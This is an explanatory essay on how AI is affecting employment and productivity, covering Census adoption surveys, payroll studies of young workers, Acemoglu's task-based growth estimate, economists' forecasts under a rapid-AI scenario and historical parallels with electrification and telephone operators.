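Besides reading images, radiologists talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. Mousa cites a study in which reading images took up only 36% of their time. If AI did all the reading, a radiologist would need 64% as much time per patient and could handle 56% more patients. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than 56%. Doctors tend to order more scans when scans become faster and cheaper, so the number of radiologists needed depends on demand as well as on the software.

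Occupations have usually survived this kind of partial automation. The economist James Bessen examined about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that only one, elevator operator, had since disappeared mainly because of automation.

That record is less reassuring than it looks, because most of those jobs survived on the tasks that machines couldn't do. Elevator operators lost their jobs once machines could do all of their tasks, though buildings kept them on for decades after passengers could have pressed the buttons themselves.

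### A quarter of firms, or most of them

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the two weeks ending 1 November 2026, 25.0% said yes, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Comparisons further back are misleading because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI used in any business function (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share was 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025, and that the new question raised it to about 18%. Over a third of the apparent rise since 2023 therefore comes from the change of wording.

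The question changed again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the next survey, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes barely changed. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* notes that nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

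Other counts are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for AI, apparently using data from Ramp, a payment-card company whose customers aren't representative of American businesses. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of small-business owners who had taken a Goldman Sachs training programme. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, shows that the Bureau's own figure rises when large firms are given more weight.

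| Businesses covered | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms with employees | Any business function in the past two weeks, to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | Any business function, November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | Any business function, average of six surveys to October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Businesses in the FRED Blog data | Paying for an AI product or service, September 2026 | Over half |
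| Firms in four countries | Active use, as reported by executives | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs programme alumni | Use in the business, August 2026 | 86% |

The Census figure is the best measure of how many American firms use AI, but most of those firms are small. The share weighted by employees is a better measure of whether the typical worker's employer uses AI.

A firm that uses a chatbot to edit its advertisements counts as much in these figures as one that has automated its accounting, so the figures don't measure automation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three business functions or fewer, and that 66% used it only to help people with tasks, not to take tasks over. Among AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey, 18% had fully built it into their core operations.

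Adoption counts also miss increases in use at firms that already use AI. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* uses the company's own data and finds that weekly requests to its strongest models per business user grew 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, while requests of all kinds grew 1.4-fold. OpenAI sells these models, so it has an interest in the result, but the pattern is plausible.

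### More code, and somewhat more software

If AI were already replacing large parts of firms' work, the effect should be visible in their profits or output. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of firms reported that AI had any effect, even a small one, on their operating earnings, the same share as a year before. Among firms with over $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% over the same year. Many firms are spending more on AI but cannot identify a return.

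In software, where AI is strongest, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of new software by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Coding activity measures how much programmers and their tools write. A release also requires someone to decide what to build, check it and take responsibility for it, and downloads depend on whether people want the software. The weak-links model of growth would predict this gap when machines speed up only one part of a job.

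Workers tend to report larger benefits. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* describes a European Central Bank survey in which 56% of people who used AI at work said they completed more. Those who saw no increase most often blamed the time spent checking and correcting the AI's output. Employees may be right about their own tasks even if the firm produces little more, but METR's experience with programmers suggests that some overestimate their gains.

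Managers see almost no effect of AI on jobs so far. Tabarrok reports a Census question that asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over six months. When it was last asked, between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of the firms that answered said AI had made no difference, 2.3% said it had increased employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Two years earlier the figures were 94.6%, 2.8% and 2.6%.

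Tabarrok describes these as answers from almost all firms, but they probably came only from firms that used AI. In the earlier round, only about 5% of firms used AI, yet 5.4% reported an effect on employment. If that were a share of all firms, some would have been reporting effects from a technology they didn't use. If the answers came only from AI users, the 2.0% that reported job cuts would be less than half a percent of all American firms.

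Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Their employees expect it to increase employment by 0.5%.

Some evidence suggests larger cuts. In a survey of nearly 500 European managers and lawyers by the law firm Littler, also described by Hürriyet Daily News, 28% reported job cuts linked to AI, up from 13% in 2025. The question covers "actual or anticipated" use of AI, so the figure includes firms that cut jobs before AI could do the work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that job cuts are more common at firms that use AI across more of the business and invest more in it. If deeper use causes the cuts, the average firm's experience so far will become a worse guide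 to future job losses as more firms use AI deeply.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from payroll records. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI can help with, then tracked employment by age group using data from ADP, a large American payroll company. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower relative to their peers, compared with 13% lower in the first version a year earlier.

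The 19% gap compares these young people's employment in more exposed occupations with their employment in less exposed ones. It isn't the share who lost their jobs. For example, the gap would arise if employment grew by 10% in the less exposed occupations and fell by 11% in the more exposed ones. Firms can also produce it by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing anyone. The effect barely shows in national employment because this age group is less than a tenth of the workforce and only some of it works in exposed jobs.

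The gap may have causes other than AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic then hired much less. The Stanford researchers compare workers within the same firm, so a hiring freeze that affects everyone equally can't create a gap. But a firm that had taken on too many junior programmers might stop hiring only junior programmers. The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause, because the gap began to open soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when very few firms were using AI to produce anything.

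Denmark allows a more direct test, because researchers there can link surveys about AI use to official records of pay and employment. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. They also found a fall in young people's employment like the American one. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports in its literature review that this fall wasn't strongly linked to whether the employer had adopted AI. If AI is the cause, firms that use it should be cutting back on young workers more than firms that don't.

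This is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did not have a large effect, but weaker evidence about 2026, when AI systems can do long pieces of work by themselves. Comparing employers would also miss AI's effect if a firm without AI lost customers to one that has it, or stopped hiring juniors because it expected to adopt AI soon.

The American gap has kept growing, which is hard to explain by a burst of hiring that ended in 2022. At the top 15 technology companies, the share of new hires with up to a year of experience also fell, from 15% in 2023 to 7% by late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. AI probably accounts for some of the fall in young people's employment, but how much is uncertain. Even if AI caused all of it, the effect would be far smaller than that of full automation.

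### Four numbers multiplied together

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT, contains the best-known low forecast of AI's economic effects. The paper uses Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, for small changes, the productivity gain for the whole economy equals the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving there.

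He estimates the two parts from four numbers:

- AI could substantially speed up tasks worth 19.9% of the economy.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, so it affects 0.199 × 0.23, or about 4.6% of the economy.
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost on such tasks, judging by early experiments.
- Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is 0.27 × 0.535, or about 14.4%.

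Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Total factor productivity is how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are old. The 19.9% comes from a study of what GPT-4 could do. The 23% comes from a study of whether firms could afford to build computer-vision systems for their own tasks. A general-purpose chatbot costs far less to adopt, because one company builds it for everyone. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a LessWrong post, asks why the result is so much lower than other economists' forecasts, and these two inputs explain most of the difference. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same formula would give 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year.

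Acemoglu accepts this. According to MIT Sloan, he writes that it would make a considerable difference if AI affected many more tasks within ten years or became good at making discoveries such as new drugs and materials. There has been clear progress on both since 2024. His estimate is therefore best read as a forecast of the effects of 2024's AI spreading at a moderate pace. It was never meant to cover machines that can do everything, and Hulten's theorem couldn't cover them, since it holds only for changes too small to alter the structure of the economy.

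*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses different sets of inputs to model modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a point.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast the economy on the assumption that AI progresses very fast. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research both published the paper, so it can look like two separate studies. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed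 it.

On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to the "rapid" scenario, in which no human freelance programmer, call-centre worker, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI by the end of 2030. In this scenario, AI can also write a novel of prize-winning quality and run the company that publishes it. Robots can do the most skilled factory work, and can do household chores in any home in the world faster than most people. A capability counts only if AI does the task about as reliably as a professional and for no more than the professional's salary. The scenario falls a little short of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) because it doesn't cover every task.

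The table shows the median forecasts for the US, first with everything taken into account and then assuming the rapid scenario.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | The same, if rapid | Labour force participation, 2050 | The same, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
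| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation was about 62% at the time of the survey, and ageing would lower it even without AI. Karger and colleagues attribute a little over half of the fall economists project under the rapid scenario, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Unemployment reaches only 6% in the same forecast, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

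The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full ranges of possible outcomes, they found about a 14% chance in the rapid scenario that labor force participation would be below 45% by 2050. Many people would still be working, but participation would be lower than at any time in the modern US statistics.

The economists most often expected so little growth because new technology spreads slowly. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. The definition of the scenario matters too, because growth wouldn't have to jump in 2030 if AI cost exactly as much as an employee and so saved the employer nothing. But the cost of a given AI ability has fallen quickly so far, and these forecasts extend almost twenty years beyond 2030. Growth would be 3.5% by then only if adoption were very slow or machines still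 couldn't do some essential tasks.

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) highlights the study's surprising result that only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts comes from differences between the scenarios. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress. In the debate over weak links, by contrast, the two sides mostly disagree about how soon machines will master the last tasks.

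The 5.2% may understate disagreement about the technology, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. One economist in the survey expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every case, but at different times. Another might expect AI to stall in 2031. Their forecasts for 2050 would then differ because they expect different AI abilities, yet the method would count much of the difference as disagreement about economics.

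### How long installation takes

Economists who say that technology spreads slowly often have electricity in mind. The economic historian Paul David described its spread in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations began selling electricity in American cities in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity then grew quickly in the 1920s.

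At first, owners replaced the factory's steam engine with one large electric motor, which turned the same shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but the large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed several floors packed around a central shaft, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work in light, single-storey buildings. But that meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still made money. Architects, engineers and managers also had to learn to design and run the new kind.

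Many firms today use AI the way those owners used the single large motor. They add it to an existing process and save a little time at each step. Larger gains may require redesigning the process around AI, and someone has to work out how to do that.

Unlike electric motors, AI can help to install itself. A capable AI system could map a firm's processes, write the software that connects its databases, and train the staff. Software also needs no new buildings. The adoption lag for office work should therefore be shorter than it was for electricity, possibly much shorter.

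AI wouldn't eliminate the delay in automating an industry. Suppose an insurance company needs ten years to change over, four for technical work and redesign and six for getting regulators' approval, waiting for contracts to end and persuading managers to give up control. If AI does the technical work and redesign in six months, the change still takes six and a half years. New companies can avoid some of that delay because they start without the old contracts and managers, and they may replace incumbents before the incumbents can change. Automating physical work also requires building robots.

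The Census data show a slight acceleration. The share of firms using AI rose by 3.3 percentage points in the six months to mid-May 2026 and by 4.0 points in the following four and a half months. Better products could explain the acceleration as well as products that install themselves could, and part of it may be noise. Over short periods, firms have so far adopted AI about as fast as they planned to, with no sign of a sudden rush. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June was in line with that. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in the first months of 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and that the actual shares were about the same or slightly higher.

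### What half-automated work can tell us

Small effects on employment in 2026 are roughly what we should expect whether machines will be able to do everything by 2045 or not for another century, because in both cases AI can do only some tasks today and people do the rest. Suppose the two cases start out equally likely, and effects as small as today's have an 80% chance of appearing in the first case and a 90% chance in the second. Seeing such small effects should then lower the probability of the first case only slightly, from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 47%.

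A stable labour market today does not show that later automation will do workers little harm, because in the simple wage model pay can rise for a long time before it collapses. The current data are much more useful for judging how long firms take to use an ability once AI has it, which so far has usually been years.

Cases where machines took over a whole occupation are more informative. Inventors patented automatic telephone exchanges around 1890. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began installing them in 1919 and finished only in 1978, partly because the switches had to work with the rest of the system. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened in each city when the local exchange changed over. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women, and most of those jobs disappeared at once. Women who were already operators were less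 likely to be working ten years later, and those who were working often had worse-paid jobs. The next generation of young women was as likely to have a job as before, mostly because there was demand for secretaries and restaurant staff, so the adjustment depended on other work that machines couldn't do.
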